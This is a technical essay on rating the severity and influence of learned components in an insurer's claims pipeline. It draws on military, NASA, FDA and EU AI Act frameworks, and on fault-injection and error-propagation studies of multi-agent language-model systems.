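The military standard defines a mishap in terms of death, injury, illness, and damage to property or the environment. A customer who loses the right to appeal has suffered none of these, and neither has a patient who waits three months in pain for a treatment her policy covers, unless the raters count the pain as an injury. On a scale that covers only physical harm and financial loss, such losses are rated negligible by default.

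For loss of rights, it is better to describe each category by what happens to the person than by an amount in euros. Compensation payments depend on what courts award and who complains, and people who don't know that a decision was wrong don't complain. At the insurer, losing a right could be marginal if a phone call restores it within days, and critical if the loss is permanent or leaves somebody without necessary care. Care that comes too late to prevent death is catastrophic. Raters then take the worst column, as they do for injuries and money.

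Annex III of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lists high-risk uses of AI, including selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, setting prices for life and health insurance, prioritising emergency patients, and helping public authorities decide who receives benefits and healthcare services. A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

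The obligations for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Act also requires the European Commission to provide guidelines with examples of uses that are and are not high-risk.

"High-risk" is a yes-or-no legal classification, so it doesn't correspond to one of the four severity categories. A sensible convention is to rate any decision that falls under Annex III as at least critical. Decisions outside the annex can also be severe. For example, the annex's health insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims, so a private insurer's refusal to cover treatment may fall outside the annex, unless the insurer is acting for a public authority. Raters should still rate the refusal as catastrophic, because the patient could die.

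### The insurer's four decisions

The illustrative ratings for a single wrong decision are as follows.

| Final decision | Worst credible outcome | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Send a letter | A customer is confused until a second letter corrects the first | Negligible |
| Pay up to 5,000 euros without review | The money goes to the wrong person and never comes back | Marginal |
| Pay a larger claim after an adjuster approves it | The insurer wrongly pays a hospital bill of 400,000 euros | Critical |
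| Refuse urgent treatment without review | The patient dies | Catastrophic |

The small payment is rated marginal because 5,000 euros lies between the insurer's thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000 euros. The record lists the batch separately, as critical, because the possible loss is 2 million euros.

The large payment is rated critical because 400,000 euros is between the thresholds of 100,000 and 10 million euros. The adjuster's approval can lower the risk level, but not this rating. The example assumes that large claims are rare enough that an error shared across a batch of them would cost less than 10 million euros before someone notices. At an insurer with more large claims, the batch would be rated catastrophic.

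The refusal is catastrophic because the patient could plausibly die, which is irreversible, and may have only days to get the decision changed. Raters should give the same rating to a request the planner leaves undecided, since it counts as a form of refusal in the map.

The letter's rating is open to dispute. It assumes that letters only report decisions already recorded in the claims system, and that customers lose nothing by reading a wrong one. But a customer could lose her right to appeal if the letter gives the wrong deadline, or cancel an operation that the letter wrongly says her policy excludes. On this view, the letter's severity is at least marginal and could be critical or worse.

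The worked example keeps the letter's rating at negligible, but a real insurer should justify that rating before relying on it. It could search past complaints for customers who acted on a wrong letter, or have ordinary software insert deadlines and coverage decisions from the claims system. The rating matters most for the letter writer, because its output can't affect any final decision except the letter.

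## Carrying severity back to upstream components

The insurer's four final decisions now have severity ratings, and its five learned components get theirs from those decisions. Under severity inheritance, a component takes the severity of the worst final decision that its output can reach:

S(c) = max { s(d) : d in R(c) }

Here c is a component, R(c) is the set of final decisions that raters can reach by following the arrows forward from c, and s(d) is the severity of decision d. For the maximum, severity increases from negligible to marginal, critical and catastrophic. The Department of Defense numbers these categories from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for negligible, so taking the largest number in a spreadsheet would return the mildest decision.

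The military standard has a similar rule. It calls a hardware or software item safety-critical if analysis shows it could contribute to a catastrophic or critical hazard, even if it wouldn't cause the mishap directly. The definition also covers items installed to mitigate such a hazard. So if the insurer added a model to double-check refusals, that model would also be rated catastrophic, because a patient could die if it let a wrong refusal through.

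Averaging the severity of a component's decisions would be misleading, because most of what a busy component does is harmless. If the planner sent 1,000 letters for every refusal, the average would be close to negligible. The maximum also has a weakness, because it gives the same rating to a component that reaches one catastrophic decision and to one that reaches ten. Raters should therefore list the decisions next to the rating.

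### Working backwards through the graph

Raters don't have to trace every path separately. Any path from a component to a decision leaves through one of the component's direct successors, which are the nodes its arrows point to. The component's severity is therefore the highest severity among those successors:

S(c) = max { S(n) : n is a direct successor of c }

For a final decision, S(d) is simply s(d). This gives a short algorithm:

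1. Write the severity on each final decision.
2. Find a component whose successors all have ratings, and give it the highest of them.
3. Repeat step 2 until every component has a rating.

Step 2 cannot finish if several components form a loop, because each one's rating depends on another's. Components in a loop can all reach each other, so they reach the same final decisions, and raters can treat the loop as one node and give all its members the same rating. Raters can ignore the planner's arrow to itself, which is the simplest loop, because the planner inherits nothing new from itself.

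If a component has no path to any final decision, the algorithm gives it no rating. The diagram is probably missing an arrow, because companies rarely pay to run a model whose output nobody uses, though it may be correct to give the component no rating.

On the insurer's graph, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Order | Component | Direct successors | Inherited severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter writer | Letters (negligible) | Negligible |
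| 2 | Planner agent | Letters (negligible), small payments (marginal), larger payments (critical), refusals (catastrophic) | Catastrophic |
| 3 | Fraud scorer | Planner (catastrophic) | Catastrophic |
| 4 | Clause retriever | Planner (catastrophic), letter writer (negligible) | Catastrophic |
| 5 | Document reader | Fraud scorer (catastrophic), planner (catastrophic) | Catastrophic |

The table leaves out the adjuster, who approves the larger payments, because her approval does not change the severity carried back to the planner. The table uses the ratings for single decisions, so raters should do a second run with the batch ratings, in which small payments are critical instead of marginal. The second run gives the same five results because the planner can already refuse urgent treatment.

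### A separate call for refusals

Suppose the insurer now divides the planner's work between two calls to the language model, each with its own context. Ordinary software sends every request for urgent treatment to a refusals planner, which receives only the reader's transcript of the medical documents and the relevant policy clauses. Only this planner has permission to refuse urgent treatment. A payments planner handles letters and payments, and is the only one that receives the fraud score.

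| Component | Severity before | Severity after |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Clause retriever | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Fraud scorer | Catastrophic | Critical |
| Refusals planner | Catastrophic, as part of the single planner | Catastrophic |
| Payments planner | Catastrophic, as part of the single planner | Critical |
| Letter writer | Negligible | Negligible |

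At worst, a wrong fraud score can now cause a wrongly paid hospital bill or a long run of wrong small payments, both of which are critical. The scorer's rating fell because the insurer removed an arrow elsewhere in the pipeline. Nobody retrained the scorer, and it makes as many mistakes as before.

The lower rating holds only while that arrow is absent, and the arrow could return in several ways. If the payments planner chose which requests to forward to the refusals planner, a high fraud score could cause it to hold one back, leaving the request undecided, which the insurer counts as a refusal. A shared memory or notes field could also bring the arrow back, since the payments planner could write "suspected fraud" there. Less obviously, if a high score freezes the customer's account and the refusals planner can see the freeze, the score again affects refusals.

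The insurer could instead keep one planner and tell it in the prompt to ignore the fraud score when it considers urgent treatment. The planner would still receive the score, so the arrow would remain. The Department of Defense ranks safety measures by effectiveness, starting with eliminating a hazard through design, followed by other design changes, engineered safety features, warning devices and, last, signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. It advises against relying on that last group alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. A sentence in a prompt is closer to a written procedure than to a design change such as splitting the planner.

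If both planners use the same language model, the model should keep its catastrophic rating, because a faulty update would affect refusals as well as payments. The critical rating applies only to the payments planner's own prompt, context and permissions.

A drawback of the split is that the refusals planner can't use a high fraud score to reject an invented emergency, so the insurer will sometimes approve treatment based on a forged letter. The insurer can still dispute the bill afterwards, because the payments planner receives the score. Most insurers should find an occasional financial loss acceptable in exchange for removing one of the ways a patient could die.

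A change downstream can raise a component's rating as well as lower it. If a developer later let the refusals planner read the payments planner's case notes, the fraud scorer's rating would return to catastrophic, and the team that maintains the scorer might never hear about the change. The military standard recommends re-evaluating older software functions when they become part of a larger combination of systems.

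### When almost everything is catastrophic

The main objection to severity inheritance is that one catastrophic action gives nearly every component upstream of it the top rating. In the insurer's original design, four of the five components are rated catastrophic, so the ratings do little to help a test team with a limited budget decide where to start.

A shared context makes this worse. If the insurer added a sixth model to guess which language each customer prefers, and put the guess in the planner's context, the new model would inherit the severity of a refused emergency operation. Engineers who see a few ratings like that may stop taking any of the ratings seriously.

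An assessor should keep the inherited severity on record and adjust the risk level for the component's influence on the decision. The language guess can contribute to a refusal, but it gives the planner no information about whether the patient needs treatment. Two established methods turn a judgement about influence into a rating. One compares a model's output with the other evidence for the decision, and the other considers how much control the software has and who can intervene.

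### Influence and consequence

NASA's standard for simulations rates a simulation's influence on a decision at one of five levels, depending on how much other evidence is available. A matrix combines these with five levels of consequence. Red means the simulation is a clear candidate for all the standard's requirements, yellow means the programme's managers and the agency's technical authority decide whether to apply them, and green means there is no critical reason to apply them. The colours below are for a decision that could cause death or permanent disability.

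| Influence | Evidence behind the decision | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | The simulation alone | Red |
| Significant | Mainly the simulation, with support from another credible model or from data on a similar system | Red |
| Moderate | A balance between the simulation and other evidence | Red |
| Minor | Mainly other evidence, with limited support from the simulation | Yellow |
| Negligible | Mainly observations of the real system, with minimal support from the simulation | Yellow |

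Such a decision cannot be rated green, however much other evidence is available. When the consequence is only moderate, such as a minor injury, the rating ranges from red if the simulation controls the decision to green if it has only a minor influence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes the same two questions for AI models whose output supports claims that a drug is safe, effective or of good quality. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, draws on ASME V&V 40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics-based models of medical devices.

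The guidance defines model influence as the contribution of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question, and decision consequence as the significance of the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. A company rates the two independently, so how it uses the model does not affect the consequence rating. Model risk rises with either influence or consequence.

One of the FDA's two hypothetical examples concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The company now wants a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that people at low risk can go home. The assessment has three steps:

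1. **Define the question.** Which participants are at low enough risk to go without monitoring in hospital?
2. **Define the model's role and scope.** The model sorts participants into low and high risk, and nothing else determines where they are monitored.
3. **Rate the risk.** Influence is high because the model alone decides. Consequence is also high, because a participant whom the model wrongly sends home could have the reaction in a place without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

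In the other example, a camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence of a wrong decision is again high, because a badly filled vial can lead to a medication error. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before release, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

That medium rating is reasonable for a fault that affects a whole batch, because the sample would probably reveal it, but it is less convincing for scattered faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model passes 10 underfilled vials in a batch of 10,000, and the manufacturer measures 20 vials at random. The chance that the sample includes any of the 10 is about 2%. For these vials the model is nearly the only evidence, so its influence is high. Before raters lower a component's influence, they should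 check that the other evidence would reveal the particular error they are worried about.

The FDA recommends that companies consider both the severity and the probability of harm when they rate the consequence, but an insurer that borrows this method should use only the inherited severity. The FDA guidance also excludes cybersecurity, so its influence ratings cover only unintentional errors. A retrieved document with hidden instructions may have far more influence than an ordinary one, so raters need a threat model for that case.

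The FDA guidance still appears to be a draft. *The FDA: AI credibility becomes regulatory reality* (Davies, 2026), a trade-press article, described it as a draft in February 2026, and the US health department's guidance database still listed it as one in July 2026. Even a final version would not bind companies, because the agency's guidance documents generally contain recommendations.

### One influence level for each decision

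A component can dominate one decision and barely affect another, so raters need an influence level for each pair of component and decision. They look up every pair in the matrix and keep the strictest result:

r(c) = max { M(s(d), i(c, d)) : d in R(c) }

Here i(c, d) is the influence of component c on decision d, M is the matrix, and r(c) is the component's rating before any credit for independent checks.

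The most severe decision a component influences doesn't always give it its highest risk rating, as the insurer's fraud scorer shows. Suppose that in the original design, refusals of urgent treatment rest mainly on the diagnosis and the policy, with limited support from the fraud score. The scorer then has minor influence on refusals, which is yellow in NASA's matrix. But the score is the main evidence on whether a claim is genuine, so the scorer has significant influence on payments. A batch of wrong small payments is critical, roughly the fourth of NASA's five consequence levels, and significant influence at that level is red.

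The scorer is therefore rated red because of payments. A team that considered only refusals would have rated it yellow and tested mainly for honest patients with high scores, but it also needed to test for fraudulent claims with low scores.

The planner chooses the action, so it is red as well. The letter writer fully controls the wording of letters, but a wrong letter is negligible on the insurer's scale, so the writer is green. The language guesser from the earlier example has negligible influence on refusals, so it would be yellow.

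Adjusting for influence therefore only partly answers the objection. It moves incidental inputs out of the top class, and a pipeline with a large shared context may have dozens of these inputs. It does little to lower the rating of components that supply the main evidence for a serious decision.

### Control over the outcome

The Department of Defense asks how much control the software has, and whether anyone can intervene before the harm happens. It sorts software into five control categories:

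1. **Autonomous:** the software controls hardware that could cause harm, and no person or other system has a planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software has control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also covers software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent or control a mishap.
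3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** somebody or something else must complete the software's commands, and redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition. Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions also belongs here if several such mechanisms exist.
4. **Influential:** the software supplies safety-related information to an operator, who doesn't have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
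5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything that could cause harm nor provides or transports safety-significant information.

The category and severity together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5. An index of 1 requires the most analysis and testing, while an index of 5 requires no safety-specific work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
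|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To apply the matrix to the insurer's pipeline, raters have to read "hardware" as "final decision" and decide how to treat the operator's role. In the standard, the operator is a person who looks at a display and can doubt it, but in the insurer's pipeline the planner reads the fraud score and the transcribed letter. The planner is another learned component, and its refusals take effect without review. Raters shouldn't assume that it will check its inputs as an experienced operator might.

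With that in mind, the original design gives these results for each component's most severe decision.

| Component | Closest control category | Severity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 2 | Catastrophic | 1 |
| Clause retriever | 2 | Catastrophic | 1 |
| Fraud scorer | 2 | Catastrophic | 1 |
| Planner agent | 1 | Catastrophic | 1 |
| Letter writer | 1 | Negligible | 4 |

The planner belongs in category 1 because it can refuse treatment with no planned opportunity for anyone to stop it. The reader, retriever and scorer have no tools of their own, so they fit the part of category 2 that covers information needing immediate action. Both categories give an index of 1 when the outcome is catastrophic, so the choice between them makes no difference here.

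Category 3 requires independent mechanisms that guard against the specific fault, and nothing in the original design detects a falsely high fraud score. The team behind the fraud scorer might argue for category 3 because the planner also reads the doctor's letter and the policy, but these additional inputs don't guard against that fault.

This demand is stricter than NASA's, which lowers the influence rating whenever enough other evidence is available. The stricter demand is better for a decision that could kill somebody. A fraud score of 98 out of 100 may sway a language model far more than its designers intended, so the insurer is only assuming that the scorer's influence is "minor" until it has measured it.

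The standard's definitions make it hard to justify placing software that only supplies information in category 4, even though that seems the natural place for it. Doing so would lower the index for a catastrophic outcome to 3. In the standard, "safety-related" refers to marginal and negligible consequences, and "safety-critical" refers to critical and catastrophic ones. Software that informs a decision with potentially catastrophic consequences therefore supplies safety-critical information, which category 4 does not mention.

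Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards also read the standard to mean that software providing safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard can reach category 3 at best, which gives an index of 2. They add that machine-learning functions have particular difficulty reaching even category 3, because the AI is often the only system that reviews the data and decides what to do.

Category 5 would remove a component from safety work, whatever the severity. But it excludes even software that only transports safety-significant data, so it can't include the reader, the retriever or a cache that stores their results. The language guesser might qualify if its output is limited to a fixed list of languages.

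As with influence, raters should look up the index for every decision a component can reach. The planner can't complete a larger payment without the adjuster. If she has independent evidence and the other mechanisms that category 3 requires, these payments get an index of 3. Small payments go out without review, and a batch of them is also critical, so the planner's control over them gives an index of 1. Under the matrix, the small payments therefore need more work than the large ones, which people can easily miss if they judge risk by the size of a single payment.

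After the insurer splits the planner, the fraud scorer's index goes from 1 to 2, because its worst outcome is now critical. Its colour under the NASA method stays red, because the red rating already came from payments. The letter writer's index would change from 4 to 1 if a letter with the wrong appeal deadline turned out to be critical, because nobody reviews the letters.

Four of the five components still have an index of 1 in the original design, so the control matrix does not shorten the insurer's list. In this example, removing an arrow from the graph shortens the list more than any argument about categories would.

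### A reader that "only informs"

The document reader is a useful test case for both methods because the description of its function makes it sound unimportant. It doesn't refuse or recommend anything, so a developer could honestly say that it only provides information to the planner.

Suppose a hospital requests urgent treatment for a patient with unstable angina, a heart condition that can lead to a heart attack. The request lists the condition by its code in the international ICD-10 system, I20.0, but the scan is blurred and the reader outputs I20.9, which means angina with no further detail. The insurer's policy covers immediate treatment for unstable angina but requires a specialist's assessment first for other forms. The planner applies the policy correctly to the code it has and refuses the request.

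The planner made no error here. The reader's wrong digit determined the outcome, even though the reader had no power to make the decision. The reader's influence is therefore controlling unless the diagnosis also reaches the planner by another route.

Raters can test this by supposing that one output is wrong and everything else is right, and then looking for something in the pipeline that would contradict it. The fraud scorer can't contradict the diagnosis code, because it works from the reader's output. The policy clauses contain nothing about this patient. If the hospital also sent the code electronically to the planner, the planner would at least have two codes to compare, but the insurer would have to measure whether it detects a difference.

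By the same test, raters should judge influence separately for each question that a decision depends on, and give the component the highest level they find. A refusal depends on what the patient has and what the policy covers. The reader answers the first question and the retriever answers the second, so neither can correct the other. If the retriever misses an exception to an exclusion, even a perfect diagnosis won't reveal it. Both components are therefore controlling, though a rater who counted them as two sources of evidence for a single decision might give each half the influence and call both moderate.

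A component's influence also varies from case to case, and it should be rated at the level it has in the cases that lead to the worst credible outcome. Suppose hospitals send 95% of diagnosis codes electronically and the other 5% arrive only on scanned letters. The scans may come mostly from small hospitals at weekends, when an urgent request is least likely to get a second look. The reader's influence should therefore still be rated as controlling, even though it handles only 5% of the codes.

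### Material influence in European law

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk classification if they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Systems that look for patterns must not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. The Act sets no numerical threshold for material influence.

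Some of the examples in the Act's preamble closely resemble the insurer's upstream components. The preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and indexing, searching and text processing as examples of preparatory work. Suppose a public authority that decides who receives healthcare services bought a document reader and a clause retriever as separate products. Both vendors could cite these examples to claim the exemption, even though a single wrong digit from the reader could decide a case. It is arguable whether the exemption would hold, because the Act also ties it to the absence of significant risk.

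Vendors have a strong incentive to claim the exemption because it spares them most of the risk management, technical documentation and human oversight that a high-risk system requires. The vendor makes the initial assessment itself. It must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request, but nobody else has to agree before the product goes on sale. The FDA, by comparison, strongly encourages companies to discuss a model's risk with the agency early, which gives the agency a chance to dispute a low influence rating.

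The insurer's own teams face the same temptation, because a lower influence rating means less testing. A simple safeguard is to treat every component's influence as controlling until its team names the other evidence, states its source, and explains how it would reveal the error in the worst case. Someone outside the team should then approve the lower rating. A vendor's legal exemption can't replace this explanation.

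## Measuring how errors travel between stages

A team that wants a lower influence rating has to explain how the other evidence for a decision would reveal its component's errors. It can test that explanation with fault injection, in which testers replace the component's output with a plausible wrong value, keep the rest of each case the same, run the later stages, and count how many final decisions change.

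### Injecting a fault

A test of the insurer's document reader could run as follows, in a copy of the pipeline that can't pay, refuse or send anything:

1. Take 200 past requests for urgent treatment in which the reader transcribed the diagnosis correctly.
2. Run each request unchanged and record the decision.
3. Run it again with a wrong diagnosis code that the reader might really produce, such as I20.9 in place of I20.0.
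4. Count the requests for which the two decisions differ.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 46 decisions change. The measured rate is 46 / 200 = 23%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n cases, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.23 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 18% to 29%. It accounts for random variation in which requests were sampled, but not for a poor choice of fault.

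The choice of fault strongly affects the result. If the testers inserted random characters, the planner would probably detect the error, and the reader would appear to have little influence. The best source of wrong values is the reader's past errors.

Testers who hold the rest of the pipeline fixed should still rerun the fraud scorer on the wrong text, because the scorer works from the reader's output. If they keep the old fraud score, they measure only the reader's direct effect on the planner, whereas a real misreading would reach both the scorer and the planner.

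Some decisions would change even without a fault, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The study took 50 successful and 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of agent system and benchmark, then resumed the runs from steps that contained an error, once with the step unchanged and once with it corrected. For one maths system, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded with the step unchanged, compared with 49.4% after a correction, and the interval for the difference includes zero. For a general-purpose assistant, only 36.7% of the successful runs succeeded again on an unchanged replay. Corrections made a clear difference in four of the seven combinations, and in one of these they raised the share of failed runs that succeeded from 1.0% to 47.2%.

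The insurer therefore needs to run each request a third time, again without a fault. If 8 of the 200 decisions differ between the two fault-free runs, 4 of the 23 percentage points are probably noise, and the fault accounts for about 19.

A single rate can also hide the requests that matter most. Suppose that 150 of the 200 requests included both a scan and an electronic diagnosis code, and 50 included only a scan. The fault might change 6 decisions in the first group (4%) and 40 in the second (80%). If scan-only requests make up 5% of the insurer's real workload, the overall average is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 80% = 7.8%, which describes neither group. Raters should use the 80%, since they should rate influence by its level in the cases that lead to the worst credible outcome. They should also count changes from approval to refusal separately, because these can lead to a death, while the reverse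 changes cost money.

### Errors over many stages

Two simple models give an initial idea of how errors build up over a long chain, such as the 12 steps the insurer's planner may take in one run. Injecting an error at one point doesn't show this buildup.

In the first model, each stage has a chance e of turning a correct input into a wrong output, and no stage ever repairs an error. The output after n stages is correct only if no stage introduced an error, which has probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 2% and ten stages, the share of wrong outputs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

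In the second model, each stage also repairs a share r of the errors it inherits. Let w(n) be the share of outputs that are wrong after n stages. It has two parts: outputs that were already wrong and that stage n failed to repair, and outputs that were right until stage n spoiled them. This gives the recurrence

w(n) = (1 − r) × w(n − 1) + e × (1 − w(n − 1)), with w(0) = 0.

The share of items that are wrong, w, stops growing when repairs balance new errors, so that r × w = e × (1 − w). Here e is the fraction of correct items that each stage makes wrong, and r is the fraction of wrong items that it repairs. Solving for w gives w = e / (e + r). With e = 2% and r = 30%, that is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 6%.

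| Stages | Wrong without repair | Wrong with 30% repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 6.2% |

The model assumes that every error is equally easy to repair. Under that assumption, even a modest repair rate soon makes the error rate level off as the chain gets longer, which can look very reassuring. Suppose instead that half of the new errors are obvious, and each later stage repairs 60% of those, while the other half are plausible and are never repaired. An injection test with equal numbers of both kinds would still measure a repair rate of 30%, but after ten stages about 11% of outputs would be wrong instead of 6%, and the figure would still be rising. Nearly all the remaining errors would be plausible ones.

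Actual repair rates are hard to measure from logs. Huang and colleagues collected 1,828 runs of agent systems and used a language model to label local errors that did not alone decide the outcome. They found such errors in 54.3% of the successful runs. Excluding errors with trivial or unclear consequences, the systems absorbed 72.2% of the rest and carried 27.8% forward unrepaired.

The 72.2% figure is the wrong value for r because it covers whole runs rather than single stages and leaves out the errors that decided a run's outcome. Much of the recovery also came from the agent that had made the error. Of all 3,044 errors, the same agent corrected or worked around 34.6%, a coordinating agent stepped in for 9.8%, and another agent of equal rank repaired 1.4%. The insurer's reader processes each transcript only once, so only a later stage can repair its errors.

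### When a wrong input can lower the risk

Most pipelines branch, so a component may inherit errors from several others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, estimate the combined risk with a rule known as noisy-OR. Under this rule, an output is right only if the component makes no mistake of its own and accepts no mistake from the components that feed it:

r(v) = 1 − (1 − u(v)) × Π (1 − a(p, v) × r(p))

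Here r(v) is the probability that component v's output is wrong, u(v) is the chance that v makes its own mistake, r(p) is the same probability as r(v) but for a component p that feeds v, and a(p, v) is the chance that v accepts a wrong output from p. Π multiplies together the brackets for all components that feed v.

Suppose the insurer's planner makes its own mistake in 2% of cases. It accepts 70% of the reader's errors, which occur in 10% of cases, and 80% of the retriever's, which occur in 5%. Its risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.93 × 0.96, or about 12.5%. In a single chain, accepting 70% of errors means repairing the other 30%. If each stage also has a 2% chance of making its own error, the risk under this rule settles at 6.4%, close to the result of the recurrence.

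The rule treats incoming errors as independent, but at the insurer they aren't. A misread letter can corrupt both the transcript and the fraud score, and the rule would count that one mistake twice. Another weakness is that nobody can observe the acceptance chance while the system is running, so Liu and colleagues ask the model how far it accepted each message.

The tests of the rule used teams of four agents in three layouts, with questions from maths, medicine and programming. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On average, the rule raised AUROC by a relative 6.1% compared with the same risk scores without propagation. Even so, the reported AUROC for final outputs ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85, so the scores are too unreliable for deciding which refusals a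 person should review.

Under noisy-OR, an error upstream can only add risk. A component that rejects a bad input blocks the error, but the rule doesn't allow for the opposite mistake, in which it rejects a good one. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a method called Interaction-Effect Propagation that covers both. It learns two effects for each exchange between a sender and a receiver, d₀ for when the sender is right and d₁ for when the sender is wrong. It then weights them by the sender's estimated risk:

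log-odds of an error at v = b(v) + Σ [(1 − r(p)) × d₀ + r(p) × d₁]

The log-odds of a probability q is the natural logarithm of q / (1 − q). The term b(v) is the estimate from the receiver's own output, and Σ adds up the effects of all the receiver's senders.

Suppose the insurer's planner overrides the reader's diagnosis code, and the planner's own output suggests a 12% risk of error (log-odds of −2). Overriding a correct code adds 1 to the log-odds, and overriding a wrong code subtracts 1. If the reader has a 20% chance of being wrong, the adjustment is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and the planner's risk rises to 20%. If the reader has an 80% chance of being wrong, the adjustment is −0.6, and the planner's risk falls to 7%. The override is more likely to be right when the reader is less reliable, a result noisy-OR can't produce.

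Ganguly and colleagues compared the two methods on four-agent systems in three layouts:

- a chain, in which each agent sees only the previous agent's output
- a fully connected system, in which each agent sees all earlier outputs
- a hierarchy, in which a final agent summarises the answers of independent specialists.

Across the 54 listed comparisons on maths and medical questions, the new method had a higher AUROC than noisy-OR in 42, with an average gain of about 0.06. Some of this advantage may come from training, since the new method learns from runs with known answers and noisy-OR doesn't need them. The advantage also largely disappeared with the biggest model, which has only 4 billion parameters. When the risk scores came from that model's own token probabilities, noisy-OR was ahead in 8 of 12 comparisons.

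In the chain, carrying risk forward from earlier stages raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655, compared with using only the immediate sender's own score. This supports measuring errors along the whole path, although the gain is small.

When Ganguly and colleagues looked only at medical-question cases in the chain where the sender was right, their method could still tell wrong receivers from right ones, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.88. A receiver can go wrong even when its input is correct, and a test that injects only wrong values will miss this. The insurer should therefore also count how often the planner decides wrongly when the reader is right. It can also run the reverse test, putting the correct code into past cases that the reader got wrong and counting how many decisions improve. This gives better evidence of causation than the learned effects, which Ganguly and colleagues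 describe as associations.

### What lets a later stage recover

Whether a later stage repairs an error may depend mainly on whether it can see the original material. Bu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), using a four-stage pipeline that extracts the facts from a maths problem, sets up the calculation, computes it and formats the answer. They added a false intermediate step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output, then varied how many of the three later stages could see the original problem.

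Each arrangement also ran without the fault on the same 120 problems. Retention is an arrangement's accuracy with the fault divided by its accuracy without it.

| Model | Accuracy without fault, no later stage sees the problem | Retention, no later stage sees the problem | Retention, all three see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 29% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 23% | 71% |
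| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 67% | 96% |

The Llama figures are weak evidence about faults because that model solved so few problems even without them. Its 67% figure has an interval from 41% to 100%, so the fault may not have reduced its accuracy at all. The fault eliminated most of the other three models' accuracy, and access to the problem restored much of it.

Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the first stage after the fault. On Qwen3-14B, doing this for that stage alone raised retention from 37% to 76% and added about 60 tokens per problem in a pipeline that used about 918. To rule out the longer prompt as the cause, Bu and colleagues replaced words in the problem with blanks. Retention on that model was 22% when every word was blank and rose as more words became visible.

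By contrast, passing on all the earlier stages' outputs made no detectable difference on three models and reduced accuracy on Llama, probably because those outputs contained the fault.

An inspector agent also needed to see the original problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher with an inspector that saw it than with one that didn't. An inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no results on the two Qwen models, and on the other two models, it reduced accuracy by 19 and 13 points when there was no fault to find.

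The matched runs without a fault were essential. In those runs, access to the problem raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 57% to 87%, so part of the apparent recovery was a general improvement. Bu and colleagues also settled on their analysis plan only after seeing the accuracy curves. They tested a single fault, used maths problems with checkable answers, and ran fairly small models with reasoning mode switched off, so the percentages may not apply to insurance claims.

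The mechanism probably carries over. If the insurer's planner receives only the reader's transcript, it cannot recover a digit the reader got wrong. The insurer could also give the planner the scanned letter, if the model can read images. This adds an arrow to the map from the letter directly to the planner, and may reduce the reader's influence. The insurer should repeat the 200 injections to find out, since a planner given the scan may still rely on the transcript.

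### Errors that look like normal output

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) shows why counting malformed outputs instead can mislead teams, although software can do it automatically. The experiment used 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance regulator, each in four versions: clean, compressed with details lost, missing some evidence, and containing conflicting evidence. A language model processed every version in three stages, first making a decision, then auditing it, then handling the problem cases.

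At the decision stage, 51% of outputs had the required format when the evidence was clean. That share rose to 85% with compressed evidence, 58% with missing evidence and 79% with conflicting evidence. The share of successful outputs fell from 51% to zero in all three degraded versions, but a dashboard that counted only format errors would have shown an improvement.

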